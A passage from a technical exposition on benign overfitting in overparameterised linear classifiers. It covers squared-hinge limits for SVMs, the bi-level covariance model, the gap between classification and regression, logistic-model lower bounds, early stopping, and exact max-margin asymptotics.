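This is a soft-margin SVM on the strong directions with a *squared hinge loss*, which is zero for scores above 1 and quadratic below. When all the weak parts have squared length Λ, multiplying the objective by Λ gives the ridge penalty (Λ/n)‖v‖², the same as in least squares. Least squares differs only in using (1 − y_i(s_i·v))² without the maximum, so it also penalises scores above 1.

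For weak parts that are only nearly perpendicular, Shamir proved the same statement with the loss multiplied by a factor 1 + ε, where |ε| is small and may depend on v. In the example, |ε| is at most about 0.13. As n and p grow and the weak parts become perpendicular fast enough, v comes to minimise the expected loss

E[ max(0, 1 − y(s·v))² / ‖t‖² ],

and the weak directions no longer affect predictions. For Gaussian tails, "fast enough" means roughly that p grows faster than n³. The theorem also leaves no room for a useful signal in the tail, which the bounds of Tsigler and colleagues allow.

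Whether the SVM overfits benignly then depends on whether the minimiser of this loss also minimises classification errors. It does for two Gaussian clouds with means ±μ on the strong directions and tails whose lengths do not depend on s or y. The signed score of a correctly labelled point is normal with mean v·μ and variance vᵀΣv, where μ and Σ now refer to the strong directions only. The expected loss depends on v only through these two numbers, and setting its gradient to zero gives a v that is a positive multiple of Σ⁻¹μ for every flip rate below one half. So the SVM's error tends to the Bayes risk, even though the clouds overlap and many examples are not support vectors.

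Shamir's results apply when a hyperplane separates the classes with a positive margin on the strong directions before labels are randomly flipped at rate η. The best linear rule then has error η.

- If the strong parts are bounded, there is a positive noise level, depending on the distribution, below which the SVM's error tends to η.
- Suppose that, given the label, the component of s along some direction is independent of the rest of s, and the rest is symmetric about zero. Then the error tends to η for every η below one half. One-dimensional strong parts qualify, and so do two separated symmetric clouds whose means lie on one line through the origin.

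### A data set where a few wrong labels cost half the accuracy

The noise level in the first result can be low. Shamir adapts an example by Long and Servedio with four equally likely points in the plane, all with true label +1. For a flip rate of 5% the points are

(0.05, −0.05) twice, (1, 0), and (0.05, 0.25).

The linear rule with weights (1, 0) classifies all four points correctly. But the loss is smallest at about v = (1.24, 1.86), which gives the first two points a score of −0.03. The SVM therefore misclassifies those two points and is wrong half the time.

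Without flips, a first weight of more than 20 would give every point a score of at least 1. With flips, a large first weight gives the wrongly labelled copies of (1, 0) a very negative signed score and thus a large squared loss, so the first weight stays small. The second weight grows to help classify the fourth point, which puts the first two on the wrong side of the boundary. Solving for the minimiser on these four points shows that all get the right label as long as fewer than about 3.9% of labels flip. For every flip rate below 1/12, however, Shamir's construction produces a set of points where the minimiser misclassifies some of them, so no single positive noise level guarantees correct classification for all separable distributions.

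Regression is more fragile than classification. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the same argument gives a squared loss weighted by 1/‖t‖², with no maximum. If the average label is a linear function of s, the weights do no harm. But suppose s is a single number spread uniformly between −1 and 1, y = eˢ, and the variance of the tail is proportional to y. Then the best linear predictor has slope about 1.1, while the interpolator's slope tends to zero. Changing the training loss does not help, because any loss that is zero only at an exact fit leads to the same minimum-norm interpolator. For example, when s is always 1 and the noise is skewed, the interpolator's prediction tends to the mean label, even if the goal is to minimise absolute error, for which the median is best.

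## One Gaussian cloud split by a hyperplane: classification can succeed where regression fails

Shamir's examples where regression fails rely on skewed noise or on a tail whose variance depends on the label. Muthukumar and colleagues found a gap between classification and regression on ordinary Gaussian data with an exactly linear target. For some covariances, least squares predicts the target's sign almost perfectly but predicts its value no better than always guessing zero.

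### The model

All inputs come from one distribution, N(0, Σ). Each input x has a true score f = θ·x, scaled to have variance 1. In the classification task, the true label is the sign of f, and the recorded label y differs from it with probability η. In the regression task, the learner sees f itself.

In the two-class mixture, each class has its own cloud, with few points in between when the signal is strong. Here the classes are two halves of the same cloud, and along θ each class is densest at the boundary. About 8% of examples have a true score between −0.1 and 0.1, so a small error in the direction of w always misclassifies some of them. The two halves do not overlap, however, and the Bayes risk is exactly η.

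Muthukumar and colleagues give Σ two levels of variance, in what they call the *bi-level* model. With exponents b > 1, 0 ≤ r < 1 and 0 < q ≤ b − r, let

p = n^b, k = n^r, a = n^(−q).

The k favoured directions share a fraction a of the total variance p, so each has variance λ = ap/k. The other p − k directions share the rest and have variance close to 1 when n is large. A larger q lowers the variance of the favoured directions, and at q = b − r all variances are equal. (The exponent r is unrelated to the effective rank r(Σ).)

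The vector θ points along one favoured direction, which the learner does not know. The analysis also applies to any θ in the span of the favoured directions, because they all have the same variance and rotating the inputs does not change the predictions of the minimum-norm interpolator.

### Survival and contamination

Number the directions so that θ lies along direction t. Its only nonzero coordinate is then 1/√λ. For a fitted weight vector w, Muthukumar and colleagues define the *survival* as the fraction of the true coefficient that remains in w, and the *contamination* as the standard deviation of what all the other coefficients add to a prediction:

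SU = √λ·w_t and CN = √( Σ_{j≠t} λ_j w_j² ).

The score of a fresh input is then

w·x = SU·f + CN·g,

where f and g are independent standard normal variables. The squared error of the prediction follows directly:

E(w·x − f)² = (1 − SU)² + CN².

Always predicting zero gives a squared error of 1. For classification, a mistake on the true label happens when f and w·x have opposite signs, that is, when f(SU·f + CN·g) < 0. Dividing by f² turns this into g/f < −SU/CN. The ratio of two independent standard normals has a Cauchy distribution, so

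clean error = 1/2 − (1/π)·arctan(SU/CN).

The point (f, g) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the clean error is the angle between the true and learned boundaries in these coordinates, divided by π.

The error falls slowly as the ratio grows. A ratio of 1 gives an error of 25%, a ratio of 10 gives 3.2%, and a ratio of 100 gives 0.32%. In the Gaussian mixture, a ratio μ·w/‖w‖ of 10 gives an error of about 10⁻²³.

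Good regression needs SU close to 1 and CN close to 0. Good classification needs only CN to be small compared with SU.

### How much of the signal survives

Let z be the list of the n true scores in the training set, and let A be the contribution of all directions other than t to the matrix of inner products, so that K = A + λzzᵀ. The formula for inverting a matrix after a rank-one change gives

SU = λ·zᵀA⁻¹y / (1 + λ·zᵀA⁻¹z).

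The matrix A is independent of both z and y. Most of its eigenvalues are close to Λ, the total variance of the weak directions, so zᵀA⁻¹z is about n/Λ. Similarly, zᵀA⁻¹y is about cn/Λ, where c is the average of f·y:

c = (1 − 2η)·√(2/π).

The factor √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 is the average of |f|, and it appears because the labels record only the sign of f. When the learner fits f itself, c is 1. Hence

SU ≈ cψ, with ψ = nλ/(nλ + Λ).

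The weak directions act as a ridge penalty, as in the previous section, and ψ is the fraction of the signal that remains after this penalty shrinks it.

The other directions have to fit whatever remains of the labels. After subtracting cψf, the mean square of the remainder is 1 − c² + c²(1 − ψ)², and the contamination is roughly

CN² ≈ ( 1 − c² + c²(1 − ψ)² )·( kψ²/n + n/p ).

The first term in the last bracket comes from the other favoured directions and the second from the weak ones.

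These are estimates, but Muthukumar and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on both quantities for Gaussian inputs with many weak directions. They could not directly reuse the regression theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, because the difference between a label and its true score depends on the input and so is not independent noise. The upper and lower bounds on contamination do not always match, but they are close enough to locate the thresholds in the bi-level model.

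### Three regimes

For the minimum-norm interpolator, with p and k growing with n as above, Muthukumar and colleagues prove these limits:

| Range of q | Squared error, fitting f | Clean error, fitting y |
|---|---|---|
| q < 1 − r | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − r < q < 1 − r + (b − 1)/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − r + (b − 1)/2 < q ≤ b − r | 1 | 1/2 |

The limits are the same for every flip rate η below one half. Where the clean error tends to 0, the error on recorded labels tends to η, the Bayes risk, so the overfitting is benign.

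The thresholds are easier to read in terms of the favoured variance λ. Regression succeeds when ψ tends to 1, which requires λ to be much larger than p/n. Classification needs CN/SU to vanish. The term k/n in its square always vanishes because r < 1, and the other term, n/(pψ²), vanishes if

λ ≫ √(p/n).

The two-class mixture has the same threshold, with ‖μ‖² in place of λ. When the variances are equal, both tasks always fail, which is why the test error rose with p in the earlier margin experiment with independent features.

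A larger b widens the range in which only classification succeeds. In the worked example, adding dimensions eventually made the classifier fail because the signal strength stayed fixed. Here, the favoured directions keep a fixed share of the total variance for a given n, so λ grows in proportion to p.

For example, if b = 2.5 and r = 0.5, the thresholds are q = 0.5 and q = 1.25. With n = 100 there are 100,000 dimensions, 10 of them favoured. With n = 10,000 there are ten billion, 100 of them favoured. The table uses these values and the estimates above, with 10% of the labels flipped for classification.

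| | q = 0.25 | q = 0.75 | q = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured variance λ, n = 100 | 3,160 | 316 | 3.2 |
| Surviving fraction ψ, n = 100 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| Surviving fraction ψ, n = 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.00001 |
| Squared error, n = 100 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Squared error, n = 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Clean error, n = 100 | 12% | 14% | 48% |
| Clean error, n = 10,000 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 49.8% |

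At q = 0.75, increasing the sample size a hundredfold makes the regression worse and the classifier better. At n = 100, the threshold for λ is 1,000 for regression and about 32 for classification, and λ = 316 lies between them.

### Why the sign survives when the value does not

In the middle column the fitted function shrinks towards zero, so its squared error approaches that of predicting zero. Classification still succeeds because shrinking a score does not change its sign, and the contamination shrinks faster than the signal. Noise does not cause the regression failure, because the learner fits the true scores exactly and the bi-level model always has enough weak directions to absorb noise harmlessly.

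Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with their toy problem of n evenly spaced points and Fourier features. Suppose the target is cos x. On so few points, many higher-frequency cosines take exactly the same values as cos x. Signal processing calls these *aliases*, and there are about m = p/n of them. The interpolator puts weight α on the true feature and β on each alias. To fit the data it needs α + mβ = 1, and it minimises α²/λ + mβ², which gives

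α = λ/(λ + m) and β = 1/(λ + m).

With m = 1,000 and λ = 316, α is 0.24 and β is 0.00076. On the training points the aliases all agree and together add the missing 0.76, so the predictions are correct. On a fresh point they disagree and mostly cancel, leaving a random contribution of about β√m = 0.024, a tenth of α. The prediction there is about a quarter of the correct value but nearly always has the right sign.

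Multiplying w by a constant should repair the regression if shrinkage is the problem. The best constant, SU/(SU² + CN²), reduces the squared error to CN²/(SU² + CN²). In the example with q = 0.75 and n = 10,000, this constant is about 11 and the squared error drops from 0.83 to 0.008. In *Shrinkage to Infinity*, Freeman (2025) proved for a broad class of unequal covariances that multiplying the minimum-norm interpolator by some constant above 1 improves it when the target aligns well enough with the high-variance directions. The right constant depends on the unknown Σ and θ, so Freeman estimates it by splitting the data.

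The rescaled predictor no longer fits the training data, because it overshoots every label by the same factor. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) proved that some overshoot is unavoidable in a stylised regression problem with one strong direction of variance λ and exactly perpendicular scatter. Some linear combination of the training inputs predicts well once n is much larger than p/λ², but the interpolator does so only once n is much larger than p/λ. Between these sizes, every combination that predicts well has a larger training error than always predicting zero. For λ = 100 and p = 50,000, these thresholds are 5 and 500 examples. At n = 500 the interpolator has a squared error of about 0.25, which the best combination reaches with about 15 examples.

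The condition λ ≫ √(p/n) is equivalent to n ≫ p/λ², so with one strong direction, regression has to overshoot its training labels in the same range where only classification succeeds. This conflict does not arise in classification because a classifier's predictions do not depend on the length of w.

Classification can succeed where regression fails even when the inputs are not Gaussian. *Harmless interpolation in regression and classification with structured features* (2021) reports simulations with Fourier features at b = 2.6, r = 1/3 and q = 5/6 and a ridge penalty of 0.001, in which the excess classification error fell as n grew but the regression error did not. For Fourier features on evenly spaced points, Muthukumar and colleagues prove that classification succeeds below the upper threshold but leave open whether it fails above it. *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification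 with Overparameterized Linear Models* (2023) extends the bi-level analysis to many classes and again finds sharp thresholds.

### Which regimes hold for the support vector machine

The limits above are for least squares, and they apply to the SVM if every training example is a support vector. Muthukumar and colleagues' condition for this, which covers all labellings at once, becomes

b > 2 and q > 3/2 − r

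in the bi-level model. Under it, they prove that the SVM's clean error tends to 0 for q up to 1 − r + (b − 1)/2 and to 1/2 above that. With b = 2.5 and r = 0.5, this covers classification-only behaviour for q between 1 and 1.25, but not for q between 0.5 and 1. If b is 2 or less, it covers nothing.

Hsu and colleagues closed this gap. Their condition requires r(Σ) to be much larger than n log n. In the bi-level model r(Σ) = k/a = n^(q+r), so the condition holds for every q above 1 − r and every b above 1. Their theorem also allows labels that depend on the inputs. For the SVM, this settles the whole range where only classification succeeds and the range where both tasks fail.

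The condition q > 1 − r matches the point where regression breaks down because the same shrinkage makes regression fail and turns every example into a support vector. A correctly labelled example has a held-out score of about cψ|f| plus random interference, and the SVM equals least squares when all such scores are below 1. When ψ tends to zero, the scores shrink with it and stay below 1. When ψ is close to 1 and the labels are correct, examples with |f| above 1.25 have held-out scores above 1 on average. These examples make up about 21% of the data, so the SVM and least squares differ.

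In the bi-level model, the earlier experiment with 529 examples and 12,167 features has b = 3/2 and r = 1/2. All points became support vectors from about q = 0.7, even though both of Muthukumar and colleagues' conditions fail there, since b is below 2 and q would have to exceed 1, the largest value the model allows here.

The held-out scores explain this value. With correct labels, the estimates above imply that about 2% of the scores exceed 1 at q = 0.5. The expected number of scores above 1 is between one and two of the 529 at q = 0.6, and about 0.05 at q = 0.7.

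Muthukumar and colleagues also plotted the test errors of the SVM and least squares against q, and the two curves are very similar. The regimes are not clearly separated at this size, however. Classification should succeed and regression should fail between q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, but the estimated clean error is already about 18% at q = 0.6 and 25% at q = 0.7. At q = 0.6 the ratio CN/SU eventually falls only like n^(−0.15). Halving it therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples, with p growing to match, so a data set of ordinary size may hardly show the trend that the limits describe.

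When q is below 1 − r, so the favoured directions are strong, Hsu and colleagues point out that ordinary margin bounds already show that the SVM predicts well. This works when the labels are correct, but if some are flipped, fitting them keeps ‖w‖² at or above a constant multiple of ηn/p, so the margin bound does not tend to zero.

Kaushik and colleagues cover part of this range under a different label model, in which the average label at x is a bounded function of the favoured features. Held-out scores then stay near ψ times a number no larger than 1 in size, so they can all be below 1 even when ψ is close to 1. For independent sub-Gaussian features, they prove that every example is a support vector if

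q > (1 − r)/2 and b > max(1, 3 − 2r − 2q).

This includes cases where regression also succeeds. When the labels are the signs of Gaussian scores, the held-out scores have no such limit, and the result does not carry over.

For bounded, dependent features, Kaushik and colleagues prove that the SVM's excess risk tends to zero for q between 1 − r and 3(1 − r)/2 if b > 3 and r < 2/3. Unlike the Gaussian threshold, this upper limit does not grow with b, so the proven range is narrower for dependent features.

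## Labels drawn from a logistic model: where fitting every label does harm

In the half-space model, a label is wrong with the same probability η wherever its input lies. In many real problems the uncertainty depends on the input: some cases are clear and others are close to a coin toss. Logistic regression assumes a model of this kind, in which x is drawn from N(0, Σ) and

P(y = 1 | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x·w*)).

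The best classifier predicts the sign of x·w*. Its risk, the Bayes risk, depends only on ‖w*‖_Σ = √(w*ᵀΣw*), the standard deviation of the true score. All the examples below use ‖w*‖_Σ = 2, which gives a Bayes risk of 22.2%.

The Gaussian mixture also gives label probabilities of this form, with w* = 2Σ⁻¹μ. Its two clusters can be far apart, which leaves few ambiguous examples, whereas a single cluster with bounded ‖w*‖_Σ always has a constant fraction of them. Wu and colleagues study the single cluster with Σ of rank at least n, so the training data are separable even though the distribution is not.

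They use two measures besides the zero-one risk. The *logistic risk* L(w) is the expected logistic loss on a fresh example, and w* minimises it. The *calibration error* C(w) is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability 1/(1 + exp(−x·w)) and the true one. The three are linked by

excess zero-one risk ≤ 2√C(w) ≤ √( 2(L(w) − L(w*)) ).

A classifier with nearly optimal logistic risk is therefore well calibrated, and a well-calibrated classifier classifies well. But a classifier can classify well without being well calibrated, and interpolating classifiers are the main example.

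### Probabilities that drift to zero and one

Wu and colleagues prove that if the length of w_t diverges while its direction converges, the logistic risk tends to infinity and the calibration error stays above exp(−C‖w*‖_Σ) for a constant C. This requires only that x·w vary along the limiting direction. Gradient descent on separable data produces such a sequence.

Suppose a misclassified test point has a signed score of −0.5 when w has length 1. At ‖w_t‖ = 10 its signed score is −5, so the classifier gives the recorded label a probability of 0.7%, and the loss is 5. At ‖w_t‖ = 100 the loss is 50. Because labels are uncertain, a fixed fraction of fresh examples are misclassified, so the average loss grows in proportion to ‖w_t‖, which grows like log t.

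The harm does not depend on getting the direction wrong. The table takes the ideal direction and changes only the length.

| | w* | 5w* | 50w* | Infinite length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one risk | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Logistic risk | 0.46 | 1.03 | 9.6 | ∞ |
| Root-mean-square error of the probabilities | 0 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Predicting 50% for every input gives a logistic risk of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The risk of 5w* is already higher, even though 5w* classifies as well as any rule can.

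The benign cases in the earlier sections have the same defect. If 10% of labels flip at random, an SVM can classify almost as well as the Bayes rule, but the logistic regression that converges to it gives probabilities near 1 where the true probability is 0.9. A practitioner can remove most of this harm by choosing the length of w on held-out data, though doing so cannot lower the zero-one risk.

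### A floor under every interpolating classifier

The second negative result of Wu and colleagues is a lower bound on the excess zero-one risk that holds, with high probability, for every w that fits all the training labels. It assumes that ‖w*‖_Σ lies between two positive constants and that the rank p of Σ is of order n ln n. The printed theorem gives a bound of order 1/√(ln n), but the proof supports only 1/ln n.

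The result involves the rank of Σ rather than its effective rank because the set of interpolating classifiers does not depend on how the variance is spread across features. For example, multiplying a feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 changes no prediction. The covariance only affects which interpolating classifier the SVM selects. The proof therefore begins by rescaling the inputs so that Σ = I.

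- Let w be an interpolating classifier at angle θ to w*. A constant fraction of training examples lie on the wrong side of the ideal boundary by at least 0.4. At ‖w*‖ = 2 this is about 10% of them.
- The component of w perpendicular to w* has to make up the shortfall on these m examples. It has only directions that carry no information about the labels, and in those directions the inputs are nearly perpendicular, with squared length about p. The largest margin available on m such points is about √(p/m).
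- The perpendicular component must therefore be long enough that tan θ is at least a constant times √(m/p), which is of order √(n/p).
- Turning the boundary by a small angle θ costs an excess risk of order θ², because it changes predictions only near the boundary, where both labels are almost equally likely.

Together these steps give an excess risk of at least order n/p, which is 1/ln n here. The printed proof omits the square when it bounds 1 − cos θ from below by a multiple of √(n/p). That bound is too large for small angles, where 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2.

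The larger rate cannot be true, because some interpolating classifiers do better. One such classifier starts from w* and, for each training example that w* misclassifies, adds just enough of that example's scatter to correct the label. The sum of these additions has squared length of order n/p, so the excess risk is also of order n/p. The lower bound of order 1/log n that Buna and colleagues found for interpolators in the mixture has the corrected form. In the half-space model the same argument would give √(n/p), because labels there are informative right up to the boundary and the excess risk is proportional to θ itself.

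The theorem also assumes that Σ^(1/2)w* is sparse. This does not really restrict the result, because the rescaled inputs have the same distribution in every direction, so a rotation can always place the whole signal on one coordinate.

Halving a lower bound of order 1/ln n requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million. The printed rate would require raising it to the fourth power. Wu and colleagues conclude that interpolating classifiers need exponentially many examples to reach a small excess risk, and this still holds under the corrected rate.

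The constant, however, is small. For n = 1,000 and p = n ln n ≈ 6,900, the construction above has a risk of about 22.4%, 0.2 percentage points above the Bayes risk of 22.2%. The lower bound would hardly matter if training found that classifier. But the SVM does much worse. With Σ = I, its error at this size is about 45% by the least-squares approximation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the SVM's excess risk stays above a constant, especially when the eigenvalues decay fast. This holds for Σ = I, because the error tends to 50% as p/n grows.

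### Why the benign cases survive

The floor is of order n/p whenever p is at least a large multiple of n ln n, so it falls quickly if p grows faster than n ln n. Most of the earlier theorems assume p is at least of order n², where the floor is 1/n or less. Fitting the wrong labels then does little harm, as in the worked example, because there are at least about n directions for each example, compared with only about ln n when p ≈ n ln n.

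A low floor guarantees that some interpolating classifier is good, but not that the SVM is. To do well, the SVM needed favoured directions with enough variance in the bi-level model, and a mean of length well above (p/n)^(1/4) in the mixture. The logistic model with bounded ‖w*‖_Σ and equal variances has neither.

### Stopping before the labels fit

Gradient descent passes through better classifiers on its way to the SVM. To see this, compare its path with any fixed vector u. If the step size α is small enough, convexity of the training loss L̂ gives

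‖w_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖w_t − u‖² + 2α( L̂(u) − L̂(w_{t+1}) ).

Each step therefore brings w closer to u as long as the training loss of w is above that of u. When u is the ideal classifier w*, its training loss is well above zero, about 0.46 in the example, because w* does not fit the noisy labels. Gradient descent moves towards w* until its training loss falls to that level. After that, the inequality allows w to move away from w*.

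If training stops at the first step where L̂(w_t) ≤ L̂(u), the previous iterate is within ‖u‖ of u, because the path started at the origin, and one more step adds at most 1. The stopped classifier therefore has a training loss no higher than that of u and a norm of at most 2‖u‖ + 1. For all vectors up to this norm, the training loss differs from the logistic risk by at most about ‖u‖√(tr(Σ)/n). Classical arguments of this kind gave vacuous bounds for interpolating classifiers, but this one works because the stopped classifier has a small norm and has not fitted the noise.

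Since ‖w*‖ may be infinite in infinitely many dimensions, Wu and colleagues take for u the vector w*_k, which keeps the k eigen-coordinates of w* that contribute most to the variance of x·w*. With probability at least 1 − δ, they obtain

L(w_t) − L(w*) ≤ C√( max(1, tr(Σ)‖w*_k‖²)·ln²(n/δ)/n ) + C‖w* − w*_k‖_Σ².

The first term is the error from estimation, and the second is the error from ignoring the remaining coordinates. If the distribution is fixed and k grows slowly enough with n, both vanish. In the limit, early-stopped gradient descent therefore reaches the optimal logistic risk for every problem of this form with finite tr(Σ) and ‖w*‖_Σ. By the chain of inequalities, it is then also calibrated and classifies as well as the Bayes rule.

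The rates are polynomial in typical cases. If ‖w*‖ and tr(Σ) are bounded, the excess logistic risk falls like n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors, so the excess zero-one risk falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4). Halving that bound takes 16 times as many examples, whereas an interpolating classifier needs the number of examples squared. If the eigenvalues are i^(−2), ‖w*‖ is finite and w* satisfies a mild decay condition, a second theorem, which uses a later stopping time, improves the logistic rate to n^(−2/3).

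The advantage of early stopping also depends on the covariance. If Σ = I, then tr(Σ) = p, and the bound is useless once p exceeds n. Early stopping cannot help much in that case, because n noisy labels are too few to locate w* among p equally plausible directions. The gap between stopping early and interpolating appears when the total variance is bounded but the rank is of order n ln n. There are then enough weak directions to fit the noise, and they matter little to the signal.

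The stopping rule compares the training loss with that of w*_k, which nobody knows in practice, so Wu and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time. Practitioners usually monitor the loss on held-out examples instead, which the theorem does not analyse.

The logistic risk bound still holds when the labels do not follow a logistic model, provided the rescaled inputs are sub-Gaussian and w* is defined as the minimiser of the logistic risk. In that case, however, it no longer gives guarantees for calibration or classification.

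In a simulation, Wu and colleagues ran gradient descent on 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, with eigenvalues i^(−2) and a w* equal to 1 in the first 100 coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The Bayes risk is about 29%. During training, the excess logistic risk and the excess zero-one risk both became small, then grew again as gradient descent began to fit every label.

Neither theorem covers this run. The lower bound requires a rank of at least n ln n, but the rank here is only 2n. The upper bound is at least 0.76 for every k, even with its constant set to 1, which is more than the total loss of 0.69 from always predicting 50%. The run is still good evidence that the effect appears at ordinary sizes, though it uses only one covariance and one w*.

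### Early stopping and a penalty on length

Tsigler and colleagues found that in mixtures a ridge penalty sometimes helps, sometimes does nothing and sometimes harms. For the logistic loss, stopping early resembles such a penalty. Let u_λ minimise L̂(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖², and match the two methods by setting λ = 1/(αt), so that a longer run corresponds to a weaker penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that

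‖w_t − u_λ‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2 for every t > 0.

The angle between the two solutions is therefore at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. The result holds for any convex loss with a smooth gradient, without assumptions about the data.

But for Σ = I, turning w* by 45 degrees raises the error from 22% to 32%, so the theorem does not show that the two methods perform equally well. The two methods become much closer late in training, when both converge in direction to the SVM solution. If the support vectors with positive weight span the same space as all the training inputs, which support-vector proliferation guarantees, the distance between suitably matched points on the two paths also tends to zero, even though both paths grow without limit.

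The distance between the paths can grow without bound even when the data are only two points, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), both labelled +1, with 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. Both points lie on the margin, but the second has zero weight in the SVM solution. The distance then grows at least on the order of ln ln‖w_t‖, however one matches the paths.

### Exact errors when p/n stays fixed

The bounds so far have unspecified constants. If n and p grow together with p/n fixed, the SVM's error has an exact limit. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) derives this limit for Gaussian inputs, with the label probability given by any reasonable function of a linear score. The formula for Σ = I takes only a few lines.

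Let T be the signed score y(x·w*)/‖w*‖ of a fresh example and Z an independent standard normal variable. If w has length 1 and its cosine with w* is c, the signed score of a fresh example is distributed like cT + √(1 − c²)·Z. In the limit, a classifier with cosine c and margin κ on every training example exists when

E[ max(0, κ − cT − √(1 − c²)·Z)² ] ≤ (p/n)(1 − c²).

The left-hand side measures how far fresh examples fall short of the margin κ. The right-hand side is how much of that shortfall the classifier can make up by fitting its weights in the other directions to the training set. The SVM's margin is the largest κ for which some c satisfies the inequality, and its error is the probability that cT + √(1 − c²)·Z is negative at that c.

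The proof uses Gordon's comparison inequality for Gaussian processes, which replaces the random n × p matrix of inputs with two random vectors. Setting κ to zero gives the smallest p/n at which the data are separable. This threshold is 1/2 for coin-flip labels, as Cover showed, and lower when the labels depend on the inputs.

At p = 2n the formula gives an error of about 41%. As p/n grows, the error rises toward 50% and the margin grows like √(p/n). As in the first section, the margin improves as the classifier gets worse, and Montanari and colleagues found that a standard margin bound is again never below 1. Their simulations with p = 800 closely match the exact curves.

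The steady rise is specific to this model, where every new dimension makes the target harder to find. Montanari and colleagues also consider labels that depend on 800 features while the classifier uses only the first p features. With n = 400, the error falls until p reaches 800 and rises afterwards, because the missing features act as label noise until that point and any features added later are irrelevant to the labels.

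In a third model, the inputs have d dimensions and the classifier works on p random nonlinear functions of them, like a neural network with a random, fixed first layer. For a Gaussian version of these features with the same covariance structure, the error keeps decreasing as p grows, and the classifier approaches a soft-margin classifier on the original inputs. Shamir's argument for strong and weak directions led to the same kind of limit. Simulations support the conjecture that the nonlinear features behave like their Gaussian version.

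### How rare good interpolating classifiers are

In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) test whether most interpolating classifiers are good, in which case the choice of training algorithm would hardly matter. They draw a classifier uniformly at random from all those of a fixed length that fit every label. They study both the logistic model and the Gaussian mixture, with Σ = I, a fixed signal strength and a fixed, small ratio n/p. All but an exponentially small fraction of interpolating classifiers have nearly the same error, which they characterise by two equations.

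When n/p is small, a typical interpolating classifier is a random unit vector plus about 0.8√(n/p) times a unit vector along the plain average of the y_i x_i. This correction is small because a random direction already gives each example the right sign half the time. The random part only adds noise to predictions. The SVM lies almost entirely along the plain average, so its cosine with w* is larger than the typical classifier's by a factor of about 1.25√(p/n).

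The table gives the resulting errors for ‖w*‖ = 2 and Σ = I.

| | p/n = 10 | p/n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Interpolating classifier closest to w* | 22.3% | 22.2% |
| SVM | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| Typical interpolating classifier | 48.9% | 49.9% |

The SVM beats nearly all the other classifiers but still performs much more like the typical one than the best one. Implicit bias helps, but not enough to make the resulting classifier useful.

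In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, a signal strength of 1 and values of n/p from 0.01 to 1, Chen and El Alaoui compared the typical classifier with gradient descent on the logistic loss and with a convex program that maximises the inner product with the plain average subject to fitting every label. Both algorithms came closer to the true direction than the typical classifier at every ratio, in both data models. Because the typical error is so sharply concentrated, only an exponentially small fraction of interpolating classifiers do as well as either algorithm. The Bayes-optimal estimate, which does not try to fit every label, was better still.

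This contradicts a 2021 claim by Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney that good classifiers are abundant among those that interpolate. Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to an assumption about the matrix of inner products that holds only if the distance between the class means grows with the dimension. When the distance does grow this way, the typical interpolating classifier is good. The gap between the typical classifier and the trained ones also closes as n/p rises, because the set of interpolating classifiers shrinks until its members are nearly the same.
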